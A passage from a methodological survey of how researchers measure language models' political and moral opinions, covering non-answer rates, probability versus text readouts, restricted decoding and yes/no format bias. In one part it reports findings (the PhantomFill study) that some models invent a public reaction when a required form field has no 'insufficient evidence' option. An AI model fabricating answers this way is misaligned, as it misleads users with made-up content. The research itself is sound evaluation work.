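| Refuses, or only disclaims an opinion | Non-answer without a direction |
| Argues for both sides and backs neither | Non-answer without a direction |
| Disclaims an opinion but argues for one side | Non-answer with a direction |
| Presents a middle position as its own view | Valid if the questionnaire has a middle option, otherwise a separate kind of non-answer |
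| Breaks off, or can't be read as an answer | Technical failure, to repeat or report separately |

An answer can also have the right form but contain no information about which outcomes a model prefers. In one format, Hung asked models to state how much of one outcome they would trade for another, and Claude answered exactly zero on every item Hung could score. Researchers should therefore check for constant answers as well as missing ones.

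Sorting free replies into categories can introduce errors. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, two judge models agreed on 93.9% of the labels overall, but they often disagreed about jokes. One question, put to DeepSeek with no earlier conversation, was whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Among the replies on which both judges agreed, DeepSeek declined to answer 90% of the time. By one judge's labels alone, it declined 18% of the time. The judges differed over whether a light-hearted evasion counts as a view. Because a non-answer rate can depend so heavily on the rule for borderline replies, researchers should publish that rule and have people label a sample.

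Replies that a judge model excludes as non-answers may still lean slightly to one side. In a pilot for the same study, a human coder scored replies about abortion from an earlier GPT model on a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). The judge models had excluded 555 of these replies, nearly all as refusals. The coder placed 347 of them at the midpoint of 5, 203 at 6 and five at 7. All the replies that were not at the midpoint therefore leaned towards legal abortion, but the lean was slight and the result comes from one coder, one model and one topic.

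### What missing answers do to a percentage

Suppose a model answers 20 of the PCT's 62 propositions and declines the other 42. Of its 20 answers, 15 lean left and 5 lean right. (This made-up example assumes that every proposition has a left and a right side.) Then 75% of the model's answers lean left, but the 20 answers cover less than a third of the questionnaire.

A researcher may want to know how the model would have answered if it had taken a side on all 62 propositions. If the 42 missing answers had all leaned right, 15 of the 62 answers would lean left, or 24%. If they had all leaned left, the figure would be 57, or 92%. The data alone allow any value between these two bounds. In general, with *N* propositions, *L* leftward answers and *M* non-answers, the leftward share lies between *L*/*N* and (*L* + *M*)/*N*. The bounds differ by *M*/*N*, the non-answer rate, which here is 68 percentage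 points.

Other treatments of the missing answers amount to assumptions about where in this range the truth lies.

| Treatment of the 42 non-answers | Leftward share of the 62 |
|---|---|
| Assume that all would lean right | 24% |
| Assume that half would lean left | 58% |
| Assume the same split as among the 20 answers | 75% |
| Assume that all would lean left | 92% |

The bounds are wide, but they help in judging whether this model would mostly lean left. A majority of the 62 answers is at least 32, which would require at least 17 of the 42 missing answers to lean left. That is about 40%, well below the 75% among the answers the model gave. The claim that exactly three quarters would lean left needs a much stronger assumption.

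Reading the non-answers can narrow the range. Suppose that in nine of the 42 the model disclaims an opinion but argues for only one side, six times for the left and three times for the right. Counting these nine by the side they favour gives 21 leftward replies, 8 rightward ones and 33 with no direction, so the bounds become 34% and 87%. The range is still wide, but it has been narrowed using what the model wrote rather than an assumption.

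This uncertainty doesn't arise if the question is what users see, because replies that take no side then count as answers: 15 replies lean left, 5 lean right and 42 take no side. The bounds matter only for claims about what the model would say if it took a side.

Only some conclusions from real data pass this test. In the Swiss referendum data from Barmettler, one Mistral model voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. But it declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. If it had voted no on all of those, the Romansh figure would drop to about 48%, which is still far above 17%. The conclusion that the language changed the model's votes is therefore safe, although the size of the change is uncertain.

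*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* applies the same reasoning to how assistants adapt to their users. It measures how far an assistant's stance on abortion moves on the 10-point scale for each step from a strongly conservative user to a strongly liberal one. For GPT-5.5, which declined 7% of these questions, the estimate was 0.79 points towards the user's side, with worst-case bounds of 0.32 and 1.08. DeepSeek's estimate was larger, at 1.53 points, but DeepSeek declined 76% of the questions. Its bounds ran from −2.04 to 2.76, so without further assumptions even the direction of the shift is unknown.

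Many studies avoid gaps by giving each non-answer the neutral score. Barmettler does this for the Swiss questionnaire, after removing the models with the most missing answers, and reports that the models' displacement to the left holds whatever value fills the gaps. With higher non-answer rates, the neutral score can distort the result. In the made-up case, if a leftward answer counts as −1 and a rightward one as +1, the 20 answers average −0.5. Counting the 42 non-answers as zeros changes the average to −0.16, and the model looks nearly centrist. In the abortion study, the same treatment reduced DeepSeek's measured adaptation to its users from 1.53 points to 0.36.

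Scoring refusals as neutral can also create a pattern. On climate change, Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every user it answered, but it declined far more often when the user was a sceptic. Scoring those refusals at the midpoint raised its apparent adaptation to the user from 0.20 to 0.69 points per step.

Dropping non-answers is safe only if they are unrelated to what the study measures, and there is good evidence that they are often related. In the European Social Survey, 14.9% of people did not place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13.2% did not say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. These were the two most skipped value questions in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026). The paper left both out of its main analysis because, for each one, at least one language model always refused to answer. The remaining questions were ones that people and models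 answered more often.

Models can also refuse questions about one candidate while answering them about another. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict public opinion of the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused to predict opinion of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump. An average of the predictions it gave would have covered only Trump.

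### Measuring avoidance and leaning separately

A model that declines most questions and one that gives centrist answers to every question can have the same average score. To tell them apart, researchers can measure how often a model avoids questions and, separately, which way it leans when it answers. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) does this with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In a school test, the theory estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

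Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements about economic and social policy in the United States, with advice from experts and peers. They asked models how much they agreed with each statement and let them reply in free text. A judge model then classified every reply as one of four levels of agreement or as "prefer not to answer".

The first stage looks only at whether the model avoided the statement. It gives the probability of avoidance as

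P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements. For each statement, *b* is the value of *θ* at which a model would avoid it half the time, and *a* determines how steeply the probability of avoidance rises around that point. A model whose *θ* is two units above *b* avoids the statement 88% of the time if *a* is 1, and 98% of the time if *a* is 2. Statements with a high *a* best distinguish evasive models from outspoken ones. The most informative statement in this set was about putting economic growth before economic equality.

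The second stage uses only the replies that took a stance. It estimates a new *θ*, which is now the model's position from left to right. Each step up the agreement scale has its own threshold, which can differ between statements, so moving from "disagree" to "agree" may count for more than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Scoring the replies from 1 to 4 would treat these steps as equal.

For comparison, Wachter and colleagues trained a liberal and a conservative version of two models, GPT-3.5 and the very small Llama 3.2 1B. They ran the statements 105 times on each of the six models, including the two originals. The original GPT-3.5 avoided 92.55% of the statements, while its liberal version avoided 0.42% and its conservative version 1.66%. The original Llama avoided 55.02%, its liberal version 3.54% and its conservative version 12.56%. Some further training, together with an instruction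 to reflect one side's values, was enough to remove most of the avoidance. In the second stage, both original models scored between their liberal and conservative versions.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideologically biased than other studies suggest. The first stage supports a narrower claim, that GPT-3.5 rarely took a stance when it was free not to. This agrees with what Röttger and colleagues had found with the PCT. The second stage adds little support, because a model can lean clearly to the left and still score between two versions trained to be partisan. GPT-3.5's position is also based on only the 7% or so of replies in which it took a stance, about eight statements per run.

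Separating the two stages does not solve the problem of missing answers either, because the second stage includes only the statements that the model answered. If the model avoids the statements on which it would lean most strongly, its estimated position will be too moderate, and the second-stage answers will not show the error. The bounds from the previous calculation still apply.

The method also needs a lot of data. Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that calls for at least five times as many sets of answers as statements, and collected 630. But these sets came from six models, three variants of GPT-3.5 and three of Llama, so they vary much less than answers from 630 people would. The researchers call the work a pilot study.

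A study of one or two language models can't fit such a statistical model, but it can report the same two quantities directly. In the made-up case, the non-answer rate is 68%, and 75% of the 20 answers are leftward. The researcher should also list which 20 propositions the language model answered, because a second one with the same percentages may have answered a different 20.

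## Reading the answer from probabilities or from text

Some readouts turn every reply into one of the options, so researchers cannot count non-answers, and a model that would have declined most questions seems to have answered them all.

### How each readout works

Suppose that a model receives the proposition on taxing the rich, with four options labelled A to D. At the point where its reply begins, it gives A a probability of 4%, B 2%, C 1% and D 1%. The other 92% goes to words that begin a disclaimer, such as "As" in "As an AI, I don't have political opinions". (The numbers are made up.)

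The first-token probability of an option is the probability that the model gives to its label as the first token of the reply. To get it, the researcher runs the model once on the prompt and looks up the four labels in the list of next-token probabilities. If a label corresponds to several tokens, such as versions with and without a leading space, the researcher adds their probabilities together. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) points out that the option with the highest total may not be the one the model would write. If one option has two tokens at 25% each and another has a single token at 40%, the first option has the higher total, at 50%, but a model that always writes its most probable token would write the second.

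Many commercial models return only the 20 highest of these probabilities, or none at all. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could get them for OpenAI's GPT-4o but not for Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. If a label is not among the top 20, the researcher has to estimate its probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) does this using the leftover probability. When no label has a usable probability, it records all the options as equally likely, so a model that was certain to write a disclaimer would look evenly divided between the options.

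Researchers commonly rescale the probabilities so that the options add up to 100%. Debevc and colleagues did this with the four PCT labels. If *p* is the original probability of an option, its rescaled probability is

*q* = *p* / (*p*A + *p*B + *p*C + *p*D)

In the example, the four probabilities add up to 8%, so A becomes 4/8, or 50%, B becomes 25%, and C and D become 12.5% each. These rescaled figures leave out the disclaimer. A second model that gave the options these same probabilities before any rescaling would have the same recorded result, although it always picks an option and the first model does so about 8 times in 100.

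The study of depression ratings avoids this problem by also keeping the sum before rescaling, which it calls the option mass. Here it is 8% for the first model and 100% for the second. A low option mass is a warning, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails to answer. The missing 92% might have gone to openings such as "Sure" or "My answer is" that lead to an option, and some models disclaim any opinion and then argue for one side. The probabilities outside the options are still useful. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) found that first-token probabilities clearly separate boilerplate replies, such as refusals, from other replies, even when only the 20 most likely tokens are used.

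Restricted decoding applies the same rescaling while the model writes. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the rest by *Z*, the total probability of the allowed tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

P(token, restricted) = P(token) / *Z* if the token is allowed, and 0 if it isn't

A one-letter answer has a single step, and *Z* is the option mass, 0.08. The software then never returns a disclaimer. It returns A half the time, or every time if it always picks the most probable token.

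Restricted decoding can distort longer answers, because the software rescales the probabilities at each step without accounting for later steps. For example, when the options are written out in full, a model might start its reply with "agree" 5% of the time, "disagree" 5% and "strongly" 10%. After "strongly", it nearly always continues with something like "held views exist on both sides", and writes "agree" or "disagree" only 1% of the time each. "Strongly agree" therefore has a probability of 0.1%, against 5% for "agree". Rescaling the probabilities of the four complete answers gives about 49% each to "agree" and "disagree" and 1% each to the strong versions. Restricted decoding gives all four 25%, because it picks "strongly" half the time and can then continue only with "agree" or "disagree". One-letter labels avoid this distortion because each answer takes only one step.

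The software often makes the model fill in a short form in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Ahnert and colleagues named the one field in their form "answer_option". The model also processes the field's name, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) examines whether such names work as hidden instructions.

To get a stated distribution, the researcher asks the model to write a percentage for each option. The model generates these percentages as text, so they may not match how often it would choose each option. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gave models questions from GlobalOpinionQA and the probability each answer should have, then drew 250 answers per question. The median gap between the given and actual rates was 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, where 0 is a perfect match.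 Special training reduced the gap to 0.03. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a large Llama model named very few travel destinations when asked repeatedly for one, but a single stated distribution covered 34 or 35.

In the remaining readout, the model writes freely and a person, a script or a judge model then classifies the text. Scripts need careful rules. The one in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) takes the first standalone capital letter that matches an option, which works for short replies but would record option A for an essay that begins "A fair tax system". The available categories also affect the result. Ahnert and colleagues had each model classify its own free text, but only into the survey's options, so a disclaimer would have been recorded as one of those options.

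The table applies each readout to the model in the example.

| Readout | What the researcher records | The disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | A 4%, B 2%, C 1%, D 1% | Shows up as the missing 92% |
| Rescaled probabilities | A 50%, B 25%, C 12.5%, D 12.5% | Lost |
| Restricted decoding | One option each time, A in half of the runs | Lost |
| Stated distribution | The percentages that the model writes | Lost, unless the model declines to give any |
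| Free text, then classification | A non-answer about 92% of the time | Kept, if the classifier has a category for it |

### When the first token and the text disagree

Early studies of models' opinions relied heavily on first-token probabilities, a method that suited models with no training as chatbots. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested how well it worked on chatbots. They put 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA to six models, with the options for each question in ten different orders. They checked whether the option label with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its written reply. To read the replies, they trained a classifier that agreed with human labels 99% of the time, compared with 55% for searching the text for the options.

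The first-token and text readouts disagreed on as many as 66.2% of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 model. The figure fell to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, and the smallest Llama 2 refused up to 51.4% of the time. The options included "Refused", which the first-token readout could select, so the lack of a refusal option does not explain these mismatches. Many other mismatches did not involve refusals.

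Telling the models to start with a single letter, rather than just to select an option, reduced the mismatch for five of the six but did not eliminate it. Showing them an example made the mismatch worse. When the prompt contained a dummy question with the line "Answer: C", the first-token readout for the largest Llama 2 was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the labels. If a study had kept the options in one order, whichever opinion was labelled C would have looked like the model's firm view.

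Wang and colleagues also tested the same models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The smallest Llama 2 scored 41.0% when they read its answers from the text and 34.9% when they read them from first-token probabilities. It refused every question in the moral scenarios section, but the first-token method still produced a score there.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers read from first-token probabilities or from text were more stable when the prompt changed. Using MMLU questions and four models, they added typing errors, swapped words, reordered the options and added new ones. They measured stability by entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between two answers. When they reordered the options, Google's Gemma 7B had an entropy of 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by text, while Mistral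 7B had 0.52 by both. This difference between the models matches how often their two readouts disagreed to begin with, which was 56.8% of the time for Gemma and 10.2% for Mistral. First-token probabilities were therefore about as stable as text for a model that reliably started its reply with the label.

Part of the problem was that the label was not the first token of the reply. Llama 2 began with a space and Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so the researchers tried reading the probabilities at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the answers read from probabilities slightly more stable, but those read from the text were still more stable.

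But text answers can be stable without being informative. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer any of the 895 questions about moral scenarios, so its text showed no preference for any option position. A model that always declines gets a perfect stability score, so stability figures for text should be reported with the non-answer rate.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the problem remains. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) compared the two readouts in twelve experimental cells. They agreed in direction in all six cells that varied the content of the reason, but diverged in four of the six that varied its location.

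Wang, Hu and colleagues advise reading the text whenever the mismatch rate is unknown. A researcher can estimate the rate with little effort by letting the model write out its answers to 100 of the questions and comparing them with its first-token answers. If 10 differ, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 17%.

### Predicting what a person would tick

Ahnert and colleagues found that restricted answers best match people's survey answers. This finding concerns prediction, so it need not contradict the advice to read the text. Each prompt described one survey participant and told the model that it was a political scientist predicting that person's response. The surveys covered the 2016 presidential vote in the United States, the German elections of 2017 and 2025, and seven Pew questions on social and cultural change. Ten open models produced 32 million simulated answers.

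The researchers scored the predictions for individuals with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The baseline was plain first-token probabilities. Making the model fill in one valid option raised the score by 0.148 for the American vote and by 0.242 and 0.218 for the two German votes, more than any other method. On the Pew questions, it raised the score by only 0.015, which is not statistically significant, while letting the model write some reasoning before the option raised it by 0.052.

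First-token probabilities did badly partly because they often gave no valid answer, especially with reasoning models, and the scoring counted those cases as wrong. The researchers tried limiting the first token to the options and, separately, starting the reply with "My answer is" before reading the next token. Both changes closed only part of the gap on the elections and made the predictions slightly worse on the Pew questions.

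They also varied the options, writing them out or replacing them with letters, and listing them in the original or reverse order. Among the largest models, agreement across these versions (where 1 is perfect) was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 for restricted choice and 0.76 for free text classified afterwards. Ahnert's results and Wang's therefore support each other on the weakness of first-token probabilities.

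Asking the model to state a distribution over the answers works best when the target is the spread of opinion in a group. Suppose 60% of people with a certain description vote for one party. A model that estimates this share correctly but has to choose one option will choose that party for every such person, so the simulated group will be unanimous. A stated distribution can preserve the 60%. In Ahnert's results, stated distributions matched the groups best on three of the four surveys, although their advantage over first-token probabilities was not significant on the American vote.

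First-token probabilities also keep some of the spread in answers, which can give them an advantage over a single choice. Kreutner and colleagues reanalysed the group results using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. On the Pew questions, first-token probabilities were 0.049 closer to the human answers than restricted choice was, and stated distributions were 0.168 closer. However, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* notes that first-token probabilities are usually far more concentrated on one or two answers than people's responses are. The paper also describes asking a model for 30 sampled answers in one reply, but a list that short gives only rough percentages.

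The advantage of stated distributions doesn't hold for every model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared them with repeated sampling on nine tasks about human behaviour. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution, but models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second among all the models when sampled and last when it stated percentages.

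Ahnert's comparison used QSTN, a software package by Kreutner and colleagues. QSTN can apply probabilities, restricted choices, stated distributions or free text with a judge model to the same questionnaire, so a researcher can change the readout and leave the other settings alone. Those settings can also affect the answers. In a separate test with 10.8 million answers, models rated social groups from 0 to 100 on behalf of American survey participants. Asking all 16 questions in one prompt, instead of one at a time, brought the largest Llama model's answers about 8% closer to the human distributions and took less than half the computing time, but accuracy for individuals barely changed. The package does not yet support base models or every form of restricted decoding.

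Ahnert's and Wang's studies don't conflict, because they check the readout against different things. Wang's study compares it with what the model writes, and Ahnert's compares it with what a particular person ticked. In Ahnert's study, the model also has to predict somebody else's answer, so it has less reason to disclaim an opinion. Disclaimers and refusals caused much of the mismatch in Wang's study.

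Neither study tells a researcher whether restricted decoding changes the opinions that a model gives as its own.

### Whether restricted decoding changes the reply

Most research on restricted decoding concerns tasks with correct answers, and some studies found that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models on mathematics and letter puzzles and concluded that the restriction itself is mostly not the cause. Earlier comparisons had often changed the prompt or the required format along with the restriction. When Nguyen and colleagues kept these the same, restricted decoding did as well as free decoding or better. In a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of several names, Qwen3 1.7B got 60.7% right without the restriction and 66.1% with it, using identical reasoning text. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that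 restriction may be more of a problem for very small models, which may need space to work things out and can otherwise produce a wrong answer in a valid form.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the restriction can't make the correct answer less likely. Its new probability is the old one divided by the values of *Z* at each step, and *Z* is never more than 1. But the proof assumes that the correct answer is among the allowed ones. This assumption is safe for a sum but fails in the tax example, where the model's most likely answer was a disclaimer. Restricted decoding lowers the disclaimer's probability from 92% to zero.

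In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models to describe the public reaction to a social media post. The prompt gave the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, which was too little information to tell what the reaction was. When GPT-5.5 answered in ordinary prose, it invented a reaction in 2% of its answers. When it had to fill in a JSON form with a required sentiment field and no option for missing evidence, it invented one every time, but it never did so when the options included "insufficient evidence".

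Adding a non-answer option, the easy remedy suggested by the last result, didn't work for most of the other models. The nine open models still invented a reaction 60% to 100% of the time when the form included that option. Five of them also filled in the form under restricted decoding, in about 200 trials altogether, and never chose the non-answer option in the sentiment field. The software hadn't blocked the option, since the models chose it 12 times in a less important field about how controversial the post was.

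These open models also invented a reaction in 65% to 100% of their prose answers, so the format does not fully explain their behavior. Only GPT-5.5 switched cleanly from honest answers in prose to invented ones in the required format. Claude Opus 4.8 never invented a reaction in prose, and it mostly broke the required format instead of inventing one.

Usman's second experiment, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, used a form with both fixed options and free text. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer in all 20 cases, but in the free-text field for a quotation, it never invented one and wrote that none was available. A researcher who needs a restricted answer could therefore add a free-text field for comments and check whether it contradicts the chosen option. This evidence concerns missing facts, and models may behave differently when asked for opinions, but the mechanism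 is the same because a required field doesn't allow the reply "I don't take a position".

Asking a model for JSON can affect its answer even when no software enforces the format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) had 44 models respond to simple open requests, such as naming a tree, in prose and in JSON. Their answers were more similar in JSON.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found almost no effect of format in a different setting. Eight models approved or denied requests, some of which came with an emotional story, and replied either in JSON or in free text with an explanation. The story shifted the decisions by less than one percentage point in both formats. The margins of error were about ±3.5 points, so format may still have a small effect. The models decided under rules and could state a decision in every free-text reply, so the choice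 between "approve" and "deny" excluded nothing they would otherwise have said.

The main difference between the studies is probably whether the model would have given one of the allowed answers without being restricted to them. Restricted decoding does little harm if so, but it can change the result completely when the model would have declined to answer. For political questions, a researcher can check this by running some of the same prompts without the restriction.

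### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning complicates the readout because it moves the answer later in the text. If a researcher adds "think step by step" to a prompt and then reads the first token, that token belongs to the start of the reasoning. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models that process images and text. The probability of a label as the next token is a different measurement from the answer given after reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues therefore read the first token after the reasoning ended. *Do Stop Me Now* instead gave reasoning models an empty block of reasoning and read the next token, which measures what the model would answer without reasoning.

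Probabilities after the reasoning are also harder to interpret. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tracked the probability of a "yes" as models reasoned about pairs of cases that differed in a demographic detail. The longer the models reasoned, the more confident they became, which removed some biases and created others. So a 99% probability for one label may only mean that this chain of reasoning led to it, and another run could lead to a different label with equal confidence. To see how much a model's answers vary, the researcher has to run the reasoning several times and count the answers.

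Current evidence suggests that reasoning seldom reverses a yes-or-no moral verdict in leading models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, first with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and then with light reasoning. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably chance, since verdicts varied in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios when Madur ran the same model three times at the same setting. The ethical theory given as the reason for the verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

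At the light setting, Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen used 2,639. Claude's stability may therefore only reflect how little it reasoned.

Smaller models changed their answers more when they had to explain a choice before making it. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters about support for affordable housing and how they would vote on it. When the explanation came before the choice, agreement with the original answers was 79.4% for Qwen 2.5, 70.3% for Phi-4 and 64.7% for Gemma 3. If a few percentage points matter in a survey, its designers would need to consider the order of explanation and choice as carefully as the wording of the question.

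Reasoning can also make a model's position steadier. Debevc and colleagues gave Qwen models the PCT under many combinations of prompt settings, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the social score varied less in all 24 comparisons and the economic score in 16 of them. They caution that the two modes differ in more than the hidden reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

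The extra computing used for reasoning rarely improves predictions of people's answers. Ahnert and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently bring simulated groups closer to real ones, and sometimes made the match worse. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) simulated individual survey participants and found that turning on reasoning changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points, while making each prediction 3 to 21 times slower, depending on the model.

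## Yes/no questions and what one answer mixes together

A yes/no question restricts a model more than any other format by allowing only two replies. The reply depends partly on the model's view of the issue, but it can also depend on the word "no", on which option the prompt lists last, or on a general tendency to say yes. A researcher who asks only once can't separate these influences.

### The case for two options

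Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, make the best case for two-option answers. To study how a moral outlook changes a model's politics, they gave 12 models a moral profile made of questionnaire answers that endorsed or rejected a value, such as respect for authority. The models then took the Political Compass Test (PCT). The researchers reduced the options in the moral questionnaires to "disagree" and "agree".

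The researchers needed only the direction of each moral answer, so finer distinctions would have added little. Models also tend to use the middle points of longer scales inconsistently, which adds noise. Longer scales also need longer prompts, which can distract the model from the content. With two options, a model can't avoid engaging with the statement by choosing a middle option. They add that pollsters use similar formats to reduce response biases.

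These are good reasons for what Yuan and colleagues did. The researchers chose the outlook that the moral answers described rather than measuring it, so a preference for "agree" could not distort a measurement. For the PCT answers, which they did measure, they kept all four options. They also concede that offering only two options may encourage the shallow answering it was meant to prevent.

The case is weaker when yes/no answers are the measurement. Repeating the question averages out random noise but does not remove a consistent bias towards "no".

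### The same answer to opposite questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. In its second study, which included 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, while people showed no such tendency. These models' decisions therefore changed with the phrasing of the question, even when the physical action stayed the same.

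The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A single question can't separate this from the tendency to answer "no". If the question is whether a doctor should give a drug, "no" is both the favoured word and the choice not to act. If the question is whether the doctor should withhold the drug, "no" means giving it. A model that answers "no" to both has given contradictory advice, but a study that asked only one of the questions would have recorded a clear moral position.

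Cheung told 404 Media that the bias was surprising because people don't have it. The paper suggests that companies may introduce or amplify it when they fine-tune their models to behave well.

Newer models still do this. Huang gave three of them pairs of opposite questions taken from the 2025 study or modelled on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions more often than "yes" to both, by 86 percentage points. The difference was 58 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 33 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The Luna figure is less certain because the model's answers to one unchanged pair moved by 17 points between two rounds of testing.

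### Two numbers from a pair of questions

In the main experiment, Huang tried to find out what this bias consists of. The 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues, covered matters such as assisted suicide, killing a tyrant and an overcrowded lifeboat. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered them in 23 configurations, which differed in the model and in how much reasoning it could do. Each of the 1,353,104 requests started a new conversation. Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

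In the basic pair of questions, only one word changes. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of a course of action, and the other asks "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let *p*₊ be the share of replies that favour the act when the question is "approve", which is the share of "yes". Let *p*₋ be the share that favour it when the question is "oppose", which is the share of "no". Then

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

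The stance *z* runs from −1 (always against the act) to +1 (always in favour). The format pull *b* is positive if the model tends to answer "yes" whatever the question, and negative if it tends to answer "no".

In a made-up example, a model says "yes" to "approve?" 80% of the time and "yes" to "oppose?" 70% of the time. Then *p*₊ is 0.8 and *p*₋ is 0.3, since only 30% of the replies to the second question favour the act. The stance is 0.1 and the format pull is 0.5, so the model has almost no stance and a strong tendency to say "yes". A researcher who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model was firmly in favour, and one who asked only the second would have concluded that it was against.

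On the same scale from −1 to +1, the score from the "approve" question alone is 2*p*₊ − 1, which equals *z* + *b*. In this example it is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The "oppose" question alone gives *z* − *b*, or −0.4. Repeating either question gives a more precise estimate of *z* + *b* or *z* − *b*, but can't separate the stance *z* from *b*.

One question may not even show whether the model's stance is positive or negative. If *p*₊ is 0.8 and nobody has asked the opposite question, *p*₋ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the stance could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8. Most published yes/no results have this ambiguity, unless separate evidence shows that the model's format pull is small.

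The format pull equals the share of question pairs that get "yes" twice minus the share that get "no" twice. A pull of 0.5 therefore means that in at least half of the pairs, one of the model's answers approves of an act and the other opposes the same act.

### Position, word and verdict

When a prompt ends with "Answer ONLY with yes or no", the reply "no" is the last option in the prompt, a particular word, and the negative verdict. A model that answers "no" too often could be responding to any of these.

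Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the question separates the pull of the answer itself, *w*, from the pull of its position, *o*. Both are negative when they favour "no" in the usual order. The format pull is *w* + *o* with "yes or no" and *w* − *o* with "no or yes", so half the sum of the two results is *w* and half the difference is *o*.

For Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the format pull in the usual "yes or no" order was −0.74. About −0.40 of this reflected a preference for the answer "no", and about −0.33 a preference for the last option. By this arithmetic, printing "no or yes" would have given a pull of only about −0.07, because the two preferences would have opposed each other. A researcher who used that order would have thought Haiku almost free of bias. Haiku's preference for the last option is the reverse of the classic pattern in written surveys, where people favour the first.

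Changing the order of the words can't separate the word "no" from the negative verdict, because the word always means that verdict. Huang therefore replaced the words with labels. One prompt might tell the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another would swap the letters. Two questions, two assignments of the letters and two orders make eight prompts for each dilemma.

To analyse yes/no answers, we can score a reply as +1 if it means "yes" and −1 if it means "no". Four averages of these scores then each measure something different.

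| Before averaging the eight prompts | What the average measures |
|---|---|
| Leave the scores as they are | Pull towards the affirmative verdict |
| Reverse the scores of the "oppose" questions | Stance on the act |
| Reverse the scores where "B" means yes | Pull towards a letter |
| Reverse the scores where the "no" option comes first | Pull towards a position |

A model that always writes "A", for example, answers "yes" in half of the prompts and "no" in the other half. Its scores average 0 for the verdict, the stance and the position, and 1 for the letter.

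Replacing "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B" would not be enough, because the letters themselves also affect answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. The eight prompts account for this by giving each letter both meanings equally often.

### Two models with opposite problems

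Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning looked the most biased in the ordinary yes/no test. Its format pull was −0.91, meaning that it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this pull, and a preference for the end of the list accounted for the rest. When letters stood for the answers, the model favoured one of the letters, but its pull towards either verdict was only 0.04, so it had no general tendency to reject.

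GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, with a format pull of −0.08. When it answered with letters, its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time on questions where an unbiased model would affirm half the time. The pull was similar with numerals (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

| Model | Pull towards the affirmative verdict | Pull towards a letter (size) | Pull towards a position (size) |
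|---|---|---|---|
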